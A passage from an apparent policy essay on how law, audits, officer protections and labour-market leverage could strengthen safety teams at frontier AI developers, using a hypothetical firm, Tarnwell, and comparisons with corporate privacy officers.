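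Yew and Judge don't claim the techniques fail to protect anyone, and the companies' statements could be both self-serving and correct. Gomez and colleagues, who want more oversight inside these companies, also call the methods nascent. That immaturity is a good argument against a detailed law that might lock in the wrong test, but a much weaker one against a law that sets a broad duty and has a strong regulator. Bamberger and Mulligan would expect the broader law to help safety teams.

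The anti-regulatory argument could also weaken the teams themselves, because executives listen to them partly out of fear of regulation. If legislators see a team's published tests and decide that no law is needed, executives have one less reason to listen to the team.

Under Edelman's theory, safety documents could also become a legal defence, as grievance procedures did for employers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would write this defence into law. According to its synopsis, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Such a law would make the safety team's documents more valuable to the company but give the company less reason to fear the harms they describe.

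### A protected officer or an internal auditor

Jules Polonetsky, who became DoubleClick's CPO after its scandal, thinks privacy officers' experience is useful for AI. He told Axios that new chief AI officers in government agencies need tools, staff and authority, because otherwise the posts "can just be for show". His warning seems at least as relevant to companies with a competitor about to release a better model, a pressure that government agencies don't face.

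A legislature could give a developer's safety lead the legal protections of a DPO. These protections might matter more in AI, because a safety lead who asks for a $120 million delay has more reason to fear dismissal than a DPO who asks for a shorter consent form. The regulators' inquiry into DPOs suggests that many companies would comply only partly with such a law. Neither these protections nor the state laws would give safety staff a veto.

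Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of frontier AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no similar requirement. The pre-signing version of the bill tells auditors to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms that auditors must still assess internal controls. An auditor who took "empowerment" seriously could ask for every case in which the safety lead wanted a delay, and what happened next. The developer would still choose and pay the auditor, as Facebook chose PwC, but it could not make the fee depend on the result.

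Gomez and colleagues propose that developers also set up internal audit, an independent function that checks a company's controls and reports to the board. Banks and listed companies have long had one. The Code's eighth commitment requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risk properly, and an internal auditor could fill that role.

A DPO advises on particular projects, while an internal auditor checks whether the company's system for making decisions about them works. Tarnwell's auditor might never give an opinion on the pathogen tests, but could tell the board, as someone outside the disputes, that executives had overruled the safety lead on four of the last five releases.

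Yearly audits could fall behind model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so roughly three releases would pass between audits. They consider quarterly or continuous audits, which would keep up better but give safety teams more work. Auditing the model itself provides the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive and the results are soon out of date. Auditing how the company makes decisions is cheaper and the results stay relevant longer, but it can't show that any particular model is safe. Gomez and colleagues also repeat a warning from Jonas Schuett, who had earlier proposed internal audit for these companies, that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

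### Leaving for another job

An employee who can easily find other work risks less by objecting, and safety researchers seem to be in that position. The chairs of the Code describe an extremely tight market for them, and report that Britain's AI Security Institute hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly and paying unusually well for government work. If Tarnwell's safety lead would be hard to replace, executives have a reason to compromise.

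Privacy officers and AI safety leads can both change jobs, but privacy officers have far more employers to choose from. A CPO who leaves a bank can do much the same job at a retailer. There are perhaps 5 to 15 frontier AI developers, so a safety lead who quits over a release may find that the others release models in the same way. Safety leads can also move to government or a research group, but they usually lose day-to-day access to unreleased models and any direct say in whether the company releases them.

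Resigning also removes a critic, as it did at Twitter. The threat to leave is therefore most useful before anyone carries it out, especially if several people would go together. Former employees can still help a regulator that lacks expertise, because they know which tests a company tends to cut short and which records to ask for.
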